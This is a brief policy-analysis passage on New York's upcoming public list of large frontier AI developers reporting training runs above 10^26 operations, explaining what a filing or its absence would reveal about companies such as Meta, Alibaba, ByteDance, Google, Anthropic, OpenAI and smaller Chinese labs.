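New York will publish the first official list of developers that acknowledge exceeding 10^26 operations. The state requires large frontier developers to file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and its Department of Financial Services must then publish the list without their contact details.

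The list will be most informative about companies whose revenue is far above $500 million, such as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance, because they already meet the revenue test and only their compute is in question. If Meta files, it has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations, which the published figures for Llama 3.1 405B do not show. If Alibaba or ByteDance files, it would be the first Chinese developer known to be above that threshold. A filing by Google or Anthropic would also be informative, because only indirect evidence places their flagship models above the American threshold.

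Absence from the list will mean much less for smaller companies. Z.ai or Moonshot could be missing because it has no model above 10^26 operations, its revenue was too low in the previous year, or it failed to file. The list will also name developers, not models, so an entry for OpenAI would confirm that the law covers the company but wouldn't show whether GPT-5 is a frontier model.
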